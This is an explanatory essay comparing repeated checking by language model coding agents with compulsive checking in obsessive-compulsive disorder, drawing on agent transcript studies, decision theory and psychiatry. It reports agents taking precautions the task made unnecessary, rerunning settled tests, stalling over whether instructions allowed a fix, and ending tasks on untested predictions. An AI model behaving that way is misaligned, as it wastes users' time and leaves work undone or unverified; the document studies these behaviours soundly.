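# Excessive Checking in Language Model Agents and the Psychiatry of Compulsive Checking

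## Agents that check too much and people who check too much

A language model agent is a language model that carries out a task by itself, issuing commands and reading the results. Agents often check work that they have already checked. People with obsessive-compulsive disorder do something that looks similar, and researchers have turned some of the theories of what causes it into mathematical models. Researchers don't yet know whether those theories also explain why agents recheck their work.

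In *Over-Defense in Coding Agents Begins at Silent Forks*, Luo, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe a typical case. An agent built on Qwen3.5-4B, a small model, was told to run one named test file and report whether it passed. The agent ran the file, and five tests passed in 0.74 seconds. It then ran the same command again on unchanged code, saw five tests pass again, and submitted. In its reasoning before the second run, the agent wrote that another run "would provide a fresh execution that I can report on", although it already had a result to report.

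Just before the rerun, though, the software around the model had inserted a reminder about the required reply format. The researchers gave the same half-finished run to four larger models, four times each. Three of them submitted or reported the result every time. The fourth, GLM-5.3, reran the test in two of its four samples, writing that it would do so "in the required format to confirm". In a third sample, it issued a command that only printed the old result. The reruns may have come from misreading the reminder as a request for another run, rather than from doubt about the result.

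The second run was a confirmatory recheck, meaning a repeated check that finds no error and changes nothing. It was probably also an excessive check, meaning one expected to add too little to the evidence the agent already has to justify the time and computation it takes. In *Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) examined 1,200 runs on real software bugs and found that agents reran identical tests without trying a new fix in between in 50 to 83% of tasks, depending on the model and the software around it. Some of those reruns followed a failure or a cut-off output, so the figure doesn't measure how often agents check needlessly.

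In *ParanoiaEval*, Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) planted in each task a fact that made some precaution unnecessary. Agents took the precaution anyway in 11.2% to 58.7% of runs, again depending on the model and software. The precautions included backups and protective code as well as checks. In a follow-up study with 20 developers, unnecessary precautions lowered satisfaction by 1.27 points on a five-point scale.

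### How an agent works

A language model takes a stretch of text and computes the probability of each possible next piece. Software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. This can produce sentences or computer commands.

Developers make an agent by running a model in a loop with software called a harness. The harness first combines standing rules and the user's instruction into a text. The model generates its reasoning and a command from that text. The harness then runs the command, appends the output to the text and calls the model again. In the opening case, the harness was a simple program called mini-swe-agent, which stops when the model issues a special submission command, reaches 50 steps or hits a time limit.

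*Over-Defense in Coding Agents Begins at Silent Forks* writes a run as

τ = (s₀, a₀, o₀, …, s_T, a_T),

where s_t is the history before turn t, a_t is the command or submission at that turn, and o_t is the output that comes back. Each action is a draw from a probability distribution that depends on the history, so one history can lead to different actions. The researchers drew twelve fresh continuations from the point just before the rerun. The first that met their criteria reported the five passes and submitted. The same model, given the same text, sometimes checks again and sometimes stops.

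A model's context is the text it can read when it chooses its next action. The model has no separate record of having run a test, so it can use the line reporting five passes only if the harness hasn't cut or summarised that part of the context. This affects what counts as a repeat. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a helper agent often searches the code and returns a summary. About half of the redundant reading that Hu and colleagues counted there was the main agent fetching code that only the helper had retrieved. Although this looks like re-reading from outside, the main agent was often reading that code for the first time.

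A transcript records the reasoning, actions and results of one run, but not the computation inside the model or the probabilities of the actions it did not take. The recorded reasoning is itself text generated by the model, and it may or may not describe what produced a command. In another run from the same study, the model correctly reasons that the test has passed and writes "The test passes!" in its reply, but its next command prints the label "test passed:" and runs the test again. The repeated test could reflect doubt, a reflex, or a clumsy way of printing a report.

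Training may also cause excessive checking. Developers first train a model to imitate text by adjusting its internal numbers so that it gives a higher probability to the text that actually comes next, first in a huge body of writing and later in worked examples of good answers. They then train it by reward. The model attempts tasks, a program or a person scores the attempts, and the model is adjusted to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. For coding agents, the score is often an outcome reward, which depends only on whether the task succeeded. In the notation above, S(τ) is 1 if a program that inspects the final state of the code accepts it, and 0 otherwise. Running a test a second time doesn't change the code, so an agent that does this gets the same score as one that runs the test once. Because an outcome reward alone doesn't discourage the second run, there is good reason to consider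 training before turning to psychiatry for an explanation.

### Obsessive-compulsive disorder and checking

Obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) is a psychiatric condition marked by obsessions, compulsions or, most often, both. In *Memory Functions in Obsessive–Compulsive Disorder*, Gurrieri, Gambini and colleagues (2025) take their definitions from the DSM-5-TR, the current American diagnostic manual. Obsessions are recurrent, intrusive thoughts, urges or images that cause marked anxiety or distress. Compulsions are repetitive behaviours or mental acts that a person feels driven to perform in response to an obsession or according to rigid rules. People usually perform them to reduce anxiety or prevent a feared event, but the acts have no realistic connection with that event or are clearly excessive.

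Many people have obsessions or compulsions without having obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD). Stein, Ruscio and colleagues (2025), in *Obsessive-compulsive disorder in the World Mental Health surveys*, analysed interviews with 26,136 adults in ten countries. They estimated that 4.1% of adults have OCD at some point in their lives and 3.0% in any given year. In the preprint of the same study, 13.6% of respondents reported obsessions or compulsions at some time. To date the onset of the disorder, interviewers asked when these had first taken up at least an hour a day, caused distress or interfered with daily activities. Around three-quarters of current cases were mild or very mild. The combined lifetime figure is rough, since the new local estimates range from 0.4% in the Spanish region of Murcia to 5.5% in Shenzhen, and earlier surveys in the United States had put lifetime OCD at 2.3%.

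Checking is one of the most common symptoms of obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD). *What Checkers Actually Check* (Harkin, Miellet and Kessler, 2012) cites estimates that 50 to 80% of patients check compulsively and that about 15% of the general population do so to a lesser degree. *The Epidemiology of Obsessive–Compulsive Disorder (OCD) in Qatar* (Hamad, Masoudi and colleagues, 2026) reports a recent national survey in which checking was the most frequent symptom type, at 68.2%. A person turns off the stove, sees that the knobs are off, leaves the kitchen and then comes back to look again, even though they can explain that the stove is off. *Opening new vistas on obsessive-compulsive disorder with the observing response task* (Pickenhan and Milton, 2024) stresses that patients typically know that this is irrational.

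Some checking happens entirely in the head. Harkin and colleagues showed 35 students four letters in a grid of six positions, removed the letters, and on many trials asked for the position of a letter that had never been there. Students who scored high on a checking questionnaire took about 2.0 seconds to dismiss this trick question, compared with 1.6 seconds for low scorers, and looked longer at positions that had been empty all along. They were no more accurate, as both groups dismissed the question about 97% of the time. The participants were students, not patients, but the result gives a reason to count an agent's reasoning steps as checks when they go back over a settled conclusion, even if the agent issues no command.

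### What computational psychiatry does

Researchers in computational psychiatry describe a symptom as the result of a faulty computation. They write down what a person has to estimate, how new evidence should change the estimate, and how the estimate should lead to an action. Then they look for the part that produces the symptom when altered.

Rigoux, Stephan and Petzschner (2024), in *Beliefs, compulsive behavior and reduced confidence in control*, simulated people cooking dinner for guests. Each simulated cook's hands are either clean or dirty, and the cook cannot be certain which. At each step the cook can wash, check or cook. Washing cleans dirty hands with a certain probability, and checking detects the state of the hands with a certain probability. Both carry a small penalty, and cooking with dirty hands makes the guests ill. Each cook acts on beliefs about these probabilities and penalties,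 and the beliefs can be wrong. The researchers compared 5,000 simulated cooks who washed or checked repeatedly with 5,000 who did not, to find out which false beliefs distinguished the two groups. This is hard to establish in patients, because doubt may cause checking but repeated checking also causes doubt, even in healthy people.

Experiments with patients can use the same method. Geana, Boisseau and colleagues (2026), in *OCD Compulsions as Aberrant Integration of Uncertainty*, had 20 patients and 20 healthy volunteers play an archery game. Players shot at small enemies that came from a hidden cannon, and could use the positions of successive cannons to work out the position of a hidden spaceship, the most valuable target. They had 210 arrows, faced up to 30 enemies per cannon and could move on whenever they liked. Both groups learned where each cannon was, but only the volunteers showed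 signs of using that knowledge to locate the spaceship. The patients seldom left a cannon early. The researchers propose that in OCD the certainty a person gains about a small goal, such as having clean hands, does not carry over to the larger goal it serves, such as staying healthy. The idea is promising, but the experiment needs repeating because each group had only 20 people.

In this field an account is a theory of a psychiatric process that is precise enough to predict results. Four accounts bear most directly on repeated checking:

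- Memory distrust: people remember locking the door about as accurately as anyone else but have little confidence in the memory, and Gurrieri and colleagues describe checking as a way of compensating.
- Doubt about action: people underestimate the chance that a protective act, such as washing, has worked, which was the belief that set apart the compulsive cooks of Rigoux and colleagues.
- Habit: a cue sets off the check whatever its outcome is now worth, because goal-directed control, the choice of actions for their expected outcomes, is too weak, an imbalance that the review *Neural mechanisms underlying cognitive inflexibility in obsessive-compulsive disorder* sets out in computational terms.
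- Confidence that does not govern action: people become surer of the situation, and say so, but Pickenhan and Milton report that their behaviour seldom changes to match.

None of this is settled for patients, let alone for software. The review *Understanding learning through uncertainty and bias* concludes that patients may well handle uncertainty poorly, but that researchers still disagree about how well the results replicate and which computation goes wrong.

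### Three claims about agents and patients

Someone who compares agents with compulsive checkers could be claiming any of three things.

The weakest claim is that the behaviours look alike. An agent reruns a test that has just passed, and a person goes back to a stove that is off. Transcripts can easily support this claim, but we can't infer causes from the resemblance, because different mechanisms can produce similar repetition.

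A stronger claim is that agents and patients face the same decision problem. Neither can be sure of something important, such as whether the code works or whether the hands are clean. Each check takes effort and gives imperfect evidence, so both must weigh the effort of checking again against the risk of harm from stopping too early. Relabelling the simulated cook's actions would almost turn it into a coding agent, with editing in place of washing, running a test in place of looking at the hands, and submitting in place of cooking. The match is imperfect, since a person back at the stove has only a memory of the last look, whereas an agent's context often still contains the earlier result word for word. Even where the match is good, a shared problem only helps to work out how much checking would be right. It doesn't explain why agents or patients check more than that, and the causes may differ.

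The strongest claim is that the same faulty computation produces both behaviours, and it is the only one that uses psychiatry to explain why agents check too much. If memory distrust caused an agent's reruns, for instance, something inside the model would have to function as confidence in an earlier result. It would have to be low even when the result was sound, and raising it should stop the reruns. The opening case supports the resemblance and perhaps the shared problem, but it does not come close to showing a shared mechanism, because the format reminder would explain the rerun just as well.

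Researchers who study OCD in animals make similar distinctions. They ask whether an animal model has face validity (the behaviour looks like the symptom), construct validity (the same process produces both) and predictive validity (treatments that work in patients also work in the model). Face validity corresponds to the claim that agents' checking resembles compulsive checking, and construct validity to the claim that the two share a fault. Predictive validity is one way to test the second claim.

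None of the three claims depends on an agent feeling distress. Distress is part of the clinical picture of OCD, so a transcript full of reruns would not justify the diagnosis. But a mechanism can produce repeated checking without distress. The simulated cooks are only a few equations, yet they wash and check repeatedly. Pickenhan and Milton study compulsive-like checking in rodents, though they grant that obsessions may well be unique to humans. They also note that anxiety often makes patients' checking worse but does not always accompany it, and Geana and colleagues point out that most people with anxiety never develop compulsions.

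## When a check is one too many

To judge whether an agent or a person checks too much, we need to know how much checking is enough. Decision theory has a measure called the value of information, which is how much better a decision-maker can expect to do by learning something before acting. By this measure, a check is excessive when the information is worth less than the time and other resources used to get it.

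### What a check is worth

Suppose an agent has just edited some code, and the edit has a 10% chance of containing an error. Submitting an error costs 100, with time and money measured in the same units. A test costs 3 to run, catches 80% of errors and never fails on correct code. To keep things simple, we assume the agent can repair any error it finds for free.

If the agent submits without testing, its expected loss is 10% of 100, or 10. If it tests first, only the errors that the test misses get through, which happens in 2% of cases, and the expected loss falls to 2. The test is therefore worth 8, well above its cost. In general, if p is the chance of an error, d the share of errors that the check catches and L the loss from an error,

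value of the check = p × d × L.

Now suppose that the test passes. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the code still contains an error is

p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)] = 0.02 / 0.92 ≈ 2.2%.

A second test that catches 80% of the remaining errors reduces the expected loss by 0.022 × 0.8 × 100, or about 1.7. That is less than the 3 lost by running it, so the agent should skip it and submit. With these figures, a check is no longer worth running once the chance of an error drops below 3.75%.

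All this assumes that the second test is independent of the first, meaning that it doesn't tend to miss the same errors. Rerunning the same test usually doesn't meet this condition. A deterministic test gives the same result on the same code, so it will miss any error it missed before. Repeating it on unchanged code therefore has no value, however large the loss from an error.

Checks in written reasoning may not be independent either. *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025) examined what two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ, write after they reach an answer. Most of this verification repeated the earlier reasoning and added little that could reveal a mistake.

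Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, applied the same kind of calculation to agents deciding whether to ask a user for clarification. Their method weighs the expected gain from an answer against the user's effort in giving it. They object to the simpler rule of asking whenever the agent's confidence falls below a fixed level, because developers have to retune that level for each task. The example above shows why, since a 2.2% chance of error is low enough to stop checking when an error means a loss of 100, but not when it means a loss of 1,000.

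Checking can limit an agent's later options as well as take time. In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good argued that gathering free evidence before acting can't make a decision worse on average, but this assumes that looking leaves the agent's options unchanged. *Seen Is Set in Stone* (2026) introduces 60 small worlds in which reading a record can rule out some of the agent's later actions. The agent does best to leave the record unread in some of these worlds, while in others the record is worth reading despite the lost options.

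### Other kinds of repetition

Not all repetition by agents is checking. *Self-Verification Dilemma* (Long, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) separates rechecks from rethinks in models solving mathematics problems. In a recheck, the model goes back over a result it already has, for instance by redoing the arithmetic. In a rethink, it changes its approach or drops an assumption. A rethink may lead to a better method even if every earlier step was correct, so its value doesn't depend only on the chance of catching an error.

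Re-planning means deciding again what to do next, often without testing any result. It makes sense when the agent has learned something new. Otherwise it can replace action, as in the stalled runs Hu and colleagues describe, where agents kept reconsidering the same diagnosis without changing the code.

A retry follows a failure, so there is no success to confirm. In one of the runs that Hu and colleagues examined, Claude Code ran the same test eight times in the same way and kept getting the same module error. The agent still didn't have a usable result, although the repetition looks like compulsive checking if we only count commands. Retrying can be sensible after a dropped network connection, which may recover by itself, but it is pointless while the cause of the failure is still in place.

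In a repetition loop, a model repeats the same text or action without making progress. A loop may start as a recheck or a retry, but it may also come from the way models generate text, in which case it has nothing to do with doubt. *AgentLens* (2026) counted cyclic patterns separately from blind retries and redundant steps in coding runs. Cycles were more common in runs that failed, while blind retries and redundant steps were slightly more common in runs that passed. The paper attributes the extra retries and redundant steps to the greater length of many successful runs.

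A task can also require repeating the same action. *LAMB* (2026), a study of agents on long tasks, gives the examples of picking up several objects, mining and waiting. It also notes that an agent often has to inspect its surroundings again after changing them.

### Three working definitions of excess

Researchers rarely know the probabilities and costs needed to calculate the value of information from a check. Instead, they commonly compare the check with the evidence in the task, the state of the code, or what the check found.

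In *ParanoiaEval*, a precaution is unnecessary if the task can be done without it and it goes beyond what the stated evidence calls for. The evidence may show that a failure can't happen, that someone else is responsible for preventing it, that the user has set a limit on precautions, or that the user has accepted the risk. *ParanoiaEval* counts a targeted test of the changed code as ordinary work, but not further verification after the relevant check has passed. *Prompt-Induced Waste in Coding Agents* (2026) applies a similar standard to written reasoning and defines redundant verification as re-establishing a settled fact with no new evidence.

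Judging an agent by what it could have known comes closest to the value of information. This standard works best when somebody has written down the decisive fact. *Over-Defense in Coding Agents Begins at Silent Forks* includes instructions that state how much checking to do, such as running one named test once, and instructions that leave the agent to infer it. A program then applies fixed rules to each run and counts both skipped required checks and unnecessary added ones as faults, which is a strength. It also counts tests outside the requested scope as excess, which is debatable. The full set of tests covers code that the named test never touches, so running it once could catch a different error and be worthwhile.

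*Excess relative to an unchanged state.* Hu and colleagues divide each agent's run into the stretches between code changes. If the agent runs the same tests several times within a stretch, they flag every test run except the last, which may have influenced the agent's next decision. This is easy to automate, and when a test passes twice, it correctly counts one excess run. However, it flags the first pass, which supplied the information, instead of the second, which added nothing. *Turning Interaction History into Execution State* (2026) applies a related idea while the agent is working. Its software records what the agent has read and changed, and blocks redundant commands before they run.

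But the agent may not know what is in a file even if the file hasn't changed, so this definition can count a necessary repeat as waste. It also misses a single check that takes more work than it could save.

*Excess relative to what was corrected.* Long and colleagues label a recheck necessary if it finds or corrects an error and unnecessary if it only confirms the earlier result. Similarly, *ATTNPO* (2026) usually counts an extra verification step as redundant when the reasoning was already correct. *TrajEvolve* (2026) goes further. It removes each step from a successful run, replays the rest, and calls the step redundant if the task still succeeds. In its example, an agent has to put a clean knife on a side table and first looks in two drawers that don't contain one. All four steps of that search count as redundant, although the agent couldn't have known where the knife was.

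In the worked example, the first test is worth 8 and costs 3, though it finds an error only 8% of the time. A correction-based definition would call it unnecessary in the other 92% of cases, when it passes and changes nothing. Long and colleagues found that roughly 85 to 95% of rechecks were confirmatory, but an agent that made only worthwhile checks could produce the same figure. The definition would also approve a badly judged check that happened to find an error.

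Long and colleagues also use their hindsight labels to guide new decisions. Their method looks up how similar past rechecks turned out and discourages a new one if they rarely helped. This cut the text that models generated by up to 20.3% while maintaining accuracy, which is good evidence that many of the rechecks were excessive. But a record of how often checks find errors doesn't show how much harm those errors would do. *LAMB* avoids hindsight by judging redundancy only from what the agent could know before it acted, so searching an unexplored place isn't redundant just because the search fails.

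### Hard cases

A flaky test sometimes passes and sometimes fails on the same code, so running it again can be informative. Suppose each run has an independent 50% chance of catching an error. After one pass, the chance of an error is about 5.3%, and a second run is worth about 2.6. That is more than zero but slightly less than the run's cost of 3. A test that cost less than 2.6 would be worth repeating.

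Flaky tests can also fail on correct code, and then more checking may do harm. Suppose the original test has a 5% false alarm rate, and each false alarm leads the agent to replace correct code with faulty code. After a pass, a second independent test then has a value of about −3.1, even before subtracting the effort of running it. *Verify, Repair, Repeat, or Stop?* (2026) proposes a stopping rule for cases where both the verifier and the repairer make mistakes. In a stress test on school mathematics problems with a small model, the rule raised the share of truly correct final answers by 60.6 percentage points compared with always running five rounds of repair.

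If the output was cut off before the agent saw whether the test passed, the chance of an error is still 10% and a rerun is worth 8, even if the test is deterministic and the code hasn't changed. But if the agent saved the full output, a rerun is wasteful, because reading that output gives the same information with less work. Hu and colleagues instruct agents to capture test output and to rerun tests only when the code has changed or new evidence warrants it.

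When another program may have changed a file, an old test result becomes less reliable with time. If there is a 5% chance that another program has introduced a new error since the last test, repeating the test is worth about 4, so the agent should run it. If the project's files show that no other program can write to that code, the value drops back to zero.

Very serious errors justify more checks, though perhaps fewer than one would expect. If the loss from an error is 1,000 instead of 100, a second independent test is worth about 17, a third about 3.5 and a fourth only 0.7. This tenfold increase in loss justifies three tests instead of one. Repeating an identical deterministic test is still worthless.

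Higher stakes can even remove the reason to check. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026) analyses an agent that can act on a stored memory, abstain, or verify the memory first, which incurs a loss of its own. Suppose the memory has a 10% chance of being false, the verifier is right 80% of the time, and abstaining incurs a loss of 5. If acting on a false memory incurs a loss of 100, the expected loss from acting is 10, so without verification the agent should abstain. A confirmation would lower that expected loss to 2.7 and make acting the better choice, so verification has some value. If acting on a false memory incurs a loss of 200, the expected loss is still 5.4 after a confirmation. The agent should then abstain whatever the verifier reports, so verifying would only add to its loss.

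### Informative and uninformative checks in rats and people

In studies of people, it is often hard to tell whether a particular check was useful. In *Joint contributions of metacognition and self-beliefs to uncertainty-guided checking behavior*, Baptista, Maheu and colleagues (2021) asked 28 healthy volunteers to judge whether patterns of dots were moving left or right. The volunteers could replay each pattern as often as they liked. They sensibly replayed the difficult ones more, but at the same level of difficulty, their answers were less accurate after replays than without them.

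The researchers suggest that the replays may have confused the volunteers, because the dots appeared in new positions each time, or that repeated checking may itself impair judgement. Since the volunteers chose when to check, they may also have used more replays after their attention had slipped, in which case the replays did not impair their judgement.

The observing response task separates informative checks from uninformative ones. In the version for rats that Pickenhan and Milton review, a rat can press two levers, but only one delivers a sugar pellet at any given time, and the correct lever changes unpredictably. Pressing a third "observing" lever, at the back of the chamber, turns on a light above the correct one. If the rat presses the observing lever again while the light is still on, nothing happens. The researchers call the informative presses functional and the uninformative ones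 dysfunctional. People do a similar task on a computer, where a checking key makes a light blue square appear behind the correct symbol.

The experiments suggest that the two kinds of checking have partly different causes. Damage to the medial prefrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain, increased only the rats' informative presses. Damage to the core of the nucleus accumbens, a deeper region involved in reward, increased both kinds. When wrong choices brought an electric shock, rats made more informative presses, and at higher shock levels some also made more uninformative ones. After the shocks ended, the rats cut back on uninformative presses, except for sign-trackers, which approach a signal for food rather than the place where the food arrives.

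Patients with OCD checked more than healthy volunteers in the human version and were much less sensitive to punishment. A higher overall rate doesn't by itself show that the extra checks were uninformative, and an informative check can still be excessive if it takes too much time. Still, the task offers a useful comparison for agents. Rerunning a deterministic test while its result is still in the context is like pressing the observing lever while the light is on. If the harness has removed the result, rerunning the test can be useful, like pressing the lever after the light has gone out.

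### A fault of belief or of inquiry

Philosophers disagree about whether incessant checking involves any mistake beyond wasted effort. In *Checking Again*, Friedman (2019) imagines someone who looks at the stove dial, feels the burner, and then asks a neighbour and a friend to look too. Each check adds some evidence, so it is not obvious what is wrong with checking again. Friedman sets aside OCD and habits such as jiggling a lock without really wondering whether it is closed.

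She starts from the idea that checking is a form of inquiry, and that inquiring into a question means suspending judgement about it. It makes little sense to say that you know who won an election but are curious who won. Some evidence justifies believing an answer but still leaves room to reopen the question, which is why doctors who know which arm to amputate should look at the chart again. Evidence can also be too strong for that. Someone who has just been talking to Joe at a party can't reasonably be agnostic about whether Joe is there. A person who keeps making good new checks will eventually have evidence this strong. Any further check then requires suspending judgement without justification, even though it would still add evidence.

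This places the fault in the checker's attitude to the question. Some philosophers reject the starting point and hold that a person can know something and still check it to become more certain. Friedman's argument may also conflict with the value of information. When an error would mean a loss of 1,000, the third test is worth running even though the chance of an error is only 0.4%. If evidence that strong rules out suspending judgement, her argument counts against running it. She allows that the limit may depend on the stakes, which would reduce the conflict. She also leaves aside the person who repeats the same test, which she thinks soon becomes idle, though this is the closest case to an agent rerunning a test that has passed.

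In *Is OCD Epistemically Irrational?*, Hubacher Haerle gives the example of Amelia, a patient who hears a strange noise while driving, believes she has run someone over and searches for hours. On one view, her belief is irrational because she treats a possibility as a fact or ignores a more likely explanation, such as a pothole. But many patients recognise that their fears are unfounded, and some studies find that they jump to conclusions no more than other people do. On another view, the mistake is to keep inquiring when the evidence should already have settled the matter.

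Hubacher Haerle argues that neither view covers everyone. Some people with OCD obsessively question their own sexual desires, and their evidence may never settle the question. He thinks they follow the norms of inquiry too well, if anything. One could reply that they demand unreasonable certainty before accepting an answer.

Part of the dispute is about what kind of norms these are. Friedman, in *The Epistemic and the Zetetic*, calls norms of inquiry "zetetic" and treats them as closely related to the norms for belief. *Should Epistemology Take the Zetetic Turn?* argues that norms of inquiry are practical instead. If so, comparing a check's benefits with its drawbacks may be enough to explain what is wrong with an excessive one.

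*The Epistemic and Zetetic Irrationality of Incessant Checking in OCD* draws the most useful distinction for comparing agents with patients. In its example, Stella has had nine negative HIV tests and keeps taking more in search of certainty. The fault is in her belief if she wrongly thinks another test could give her that certainty, but in how she inquires if she knows it can't and takes the test anyway. Agents in *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026) showed something like the second fault when they kept querying a source they had judged useless. A more accurate estimate of the source's value wouldn't be enough to make such an agent stop.

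## What transcripts show about repeated checking

Researchers have counted repeated actions in thousands of agent transcripts. Repetition is common, but much of it is not checking, and some repeats that looked needless caught real mistakes. Agents also skip checks they need.

### Repeated tests and repeated reading

The most detailed count comes from Hu and colleagues. They ran 300 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real bug reports from open-source Python projects, with each of four combinations of harness and model. One was Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6, plus the smaller Haiku 4.5 for its helper agents. The other three paired mini-swe-agent with Sonnet 4.6, MiniMax-M3 or Qwen-3.5 Plus.

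The researchers looked for three behaviours. An agent re-reads if it retrieves at least five lines of code that a single earlier retrieval covered. It duplicates a script if it writes one whose shared lines with an earlier script make up at least 60% of all the lines in either. It reruns a test if it runs the same test more than once between two changes to the code. To find these behaviours, they wrote rules that sorted each step into types such as reading, editing and testing. The model GPT-5.1 sorted the 7% of steps that no rule covered.

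Agents reran tests in 49.67% of tasks with Claude Code and in 83.00% with MiniMax-M3, and the other two combinations fell in between. Claude Code averaged about 2 reruns per task and MiniMax-M3 about 5, but a minority of tasks accounted for much of the repetition. With MiniMax-M3, 50 of the 249 tasks with reruns had ten or more. Reruns made up at most 5.39% of a task's cost, or roughly two cents. The full cost is probably higher, because an agent also has to interpret each repeated result.

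The detector counts these reruns as identical because the test names match. It ignores options that change what the output shows, so an agent that reruns a test to see a fuller error message counts as repeating itself.

The researchers read examples and found three common causes of repeated checking. One was that some agents did not know how to run the project's tests. This explains Claude Code's eight failed attempts, described earlier, which ended when the agent looked through the project, found its special test runner and passed all 31 tests.

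Other agents reran tests to recover lost output. The MiniMax agent ran one test eight times within nine steps, filtering the output differently each time, because the filtered text never included the line that identified the error. It then set its own changes aside, ran the test again and found that the Python version caused the problem.

Stalled reasoning looks most like compulsive checking. On one task, mini-swe-agent with Sonnet 4.6 had a fix in place by step 66. One test still failed because it expected the old behaviour, which the agent had been asked to remove in the bug report. The agent recognised that it should either update the test or redesign the fix, but it kept going back and forth over whether its instructions allowed it to change the test. It ran one set of tests 22 times and another test 18 times without changing the code, until it ran out of steps and failed the task. Rerunning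 the tests could not help because the agent already knew the results and had not decided what to do about them.

The study does not count how many reruns each cause explains, and none of these examples is a plain repeat of a test that had passed. There is some evidence of such repeats in the rules against wasteful habits that the researchers had language models write after reviewing the transcripts. One rule warns against rerunning unchanged tests "for reassurance", and another against repeating a set of tests "just to confirm again". Those phrases are the reviewing models' interpretation, and the agents may have had other reasons.

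Re-reading was even more common than rerunning. It affected 64 to 92% of tasks and made up 5 to 11% of their cost. The researchers sorted the re-reads by when they happened:

| When the agent re-read code | Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | mini-swe-agent, MiniMax-M3 | mini-swe-agent, Qwen-3.5 Plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| After a helper agent had read it | 324 | none | none |
| Just before or after an edit | 56 | 277 | 374 |
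| Within one unbroken stretch of reading | 171 | 255 | 897 |
| At least ten steps later | 73 | 808 | 472 |
| Other | 22 | 202 | 169 |

Mini-swe-agent with Sonnet 4.6 made 1,035 re-reads, 274 of them next to an edit. Claude Code with the same model made only 56 re-reads next to an edit, so the harness affects how often they happen. Claude Code's editing tool shows the agent the updated code, while mini-swe-agent edits through ordinary shell commands, which can fail without any message. In one run, the Qwen agent issued such a command, re-read the code, saw that nothing had changed and made the edit another way. The detector flagged this re-read as waste, although the agent had used it to catch a failed edit.

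When agents re-read part of a file within a stretch of reading, they were mostly trying to find a place in it. One agent printed a 2,243-line file without line numbers and then went back for three short passages, which was inefficient but had nothing to do with doubt.

Re-reads after a long gap are harder to explain. The MiniMax agent read part of a file at step 22 and read some of the same lines again at step 194. Just before the second read, it had run one test six times while repeatedly reversing its reasoning, with phrases such as "Wait, let me check". The researchers suggest that code becomes less salient to a model as more text follows it. The MiniMax agent also had the longest runs, averaging 78 steps, which gave it more opportunities for long gaps.

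The researchers then wrote seven general principles for agents and tested whether this guidance reduced these behaviours on 200 further tasks from SWE-bench Verified and 100 from the harder SWE-bench Pro. The principles included the advice on saving output and limiting reruns described above, as well as advice to learn how a project runs its tests. Reruns fell in six of the eight combinations of agent and task set, by as much as 39% with Sonnet 4.6 in mini-swe-agent. In Claude Code, they fell by 5% on SWE-bench Verified but rose by 46% on SWE-bench Pro, from about 0.5 to 0.7 per task.

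The rules written by language models did worse, reducing reruns in only four of the eight combinations. Claude Code's rules included an instruction to run each test command once per state of the code, yet the agent's reruns rose by 13% on one task set and 25% on the other. The smaller changes may be noise, since the frequency of a behaviour varied by about 16% on average when the researchers repeated an experiment. Still, the direct instruction didn't stop the reruns. A rule against repetition doesn't help an agent get a result if it can't find the right test runner.

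### Rechecks in written reasoning

Long and colleagues studied checks that models make in their written reasoning, without running commands. They collected the reasoning of four models (Qwen3-8B, QwQ-32B, gpt-oss-20b and a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1) on four sets of competition mathematics problems. They split the reasoning into steps and had GPT-5 label a step as reflective only if it explicitly monitored, evaluated or revised the model's own reasoning. GPT-5 then distinguished rechecks from changes of strategy, and rechecks that corrected an error from those that did not.

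Reflective steps often made up a third or more of all steps. For Qwen3-8B, 40 to 58% of these were rechecks, and about 85 to 95% of rechecks were confirmatory. A human expert who labelled 1,000 of the reflective steps agreed with GPT-5 on 88.7% of them. The expert labelled 54 rechecks as corrective and 428 as confirmatory, so about one in nine fixed something.

The confirmatory label covers failed checks as well as harmless repetition. The researchers instructed GPT-5 to use it even when a recheck missed a real error, tested the wrong thing or introduced a new mistake. Better checks might have led to corrections in some of these cases. The share of confirmatory rechecks also depends on the sample. Among 10,000 rechecks collected from older competition problems, about 30% had found or corrected an error.

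In all four models, reflection made up the largest share of steps on MATH500, the easiest problem set. The researchers conclude that reflection does not reliably increase with the need for it. This would be important, because a model that checked according to the value of information would generally check more where errors were more likely. But the share of steps doesn't show how much a model reflected on each problem. Qwen3-8B wrote about 17,100 tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes) per problem on AIME 2025, a much harder set, and only 4,900 on MATH500. Unless the share of reflection was about three and a half times as high on MATH500 as on AIME 2025, the model probably still reflected more on each AIME problem.

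The suppression experiment gives better evidence of excess. When a small classifier detected the start of a recheck, the software inserted a sentence saying that the result needed no further checking and the model should proceed. Doing this for every recheck shortened the reasoning by 11 to 13% on average and lowered accuracy by 1.4 to 2.5 percentage points. The selective version described above shortened it by about 8 to 9%, and average accuracy rose by about half a point for two models and fell by 0.9 points for the third.

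The largest saving, the 20.3% mentioned earlier, came from suppressing every recheck by Qwen3-8B on MATH500. The paper's abstract attributes it to the selective method, which saved 16.8% there. So models can drop many rechecks with little or no loss, but dropping all of them does some damage.

The wording of the inserted sentence mattered too. After a short "No need to check", the model could respond with "Wait, but let me check", and the software would interrupt again. A sentence that declared the matter closed and pointed to the next step worked better. The researchers suggest that words such as "wait" lead the model back to verification. If so, some of what looks like persistent doubt may be a self-perpetuating pattern of phrasing.

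### Planning instead of acting

*The Danger of Overthinking* (2025), an early study of agents that deliberate instead of acting, examined 4,018 runs on SWE-bench Verified. It defined overthinking as favouring long internal reasoning over interaction with the environment, and scored each run for it. The scores correlated with the judgement of human experts. Agents with higher scores fixed fewer bugs, but this may be because difficult bugs cause both longer deliberation and more failures.

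*The Danger of Overthinking* describes three patterns. In analysis paralysis, an agent keeps planning future steps and makes little progress. In rogue actions, it issues several dependent commands at once without waiting for the results. In premature disengagement, it ends the task based on its own prediction of the outcome, without testing that prediction. The paper counts all three as overthinking, but only analysis paralysis resembles excessive checking, and the other two involve too little. An agent can overthink and still check too little, for example by reasoning at length about whether its code works without ever running it.

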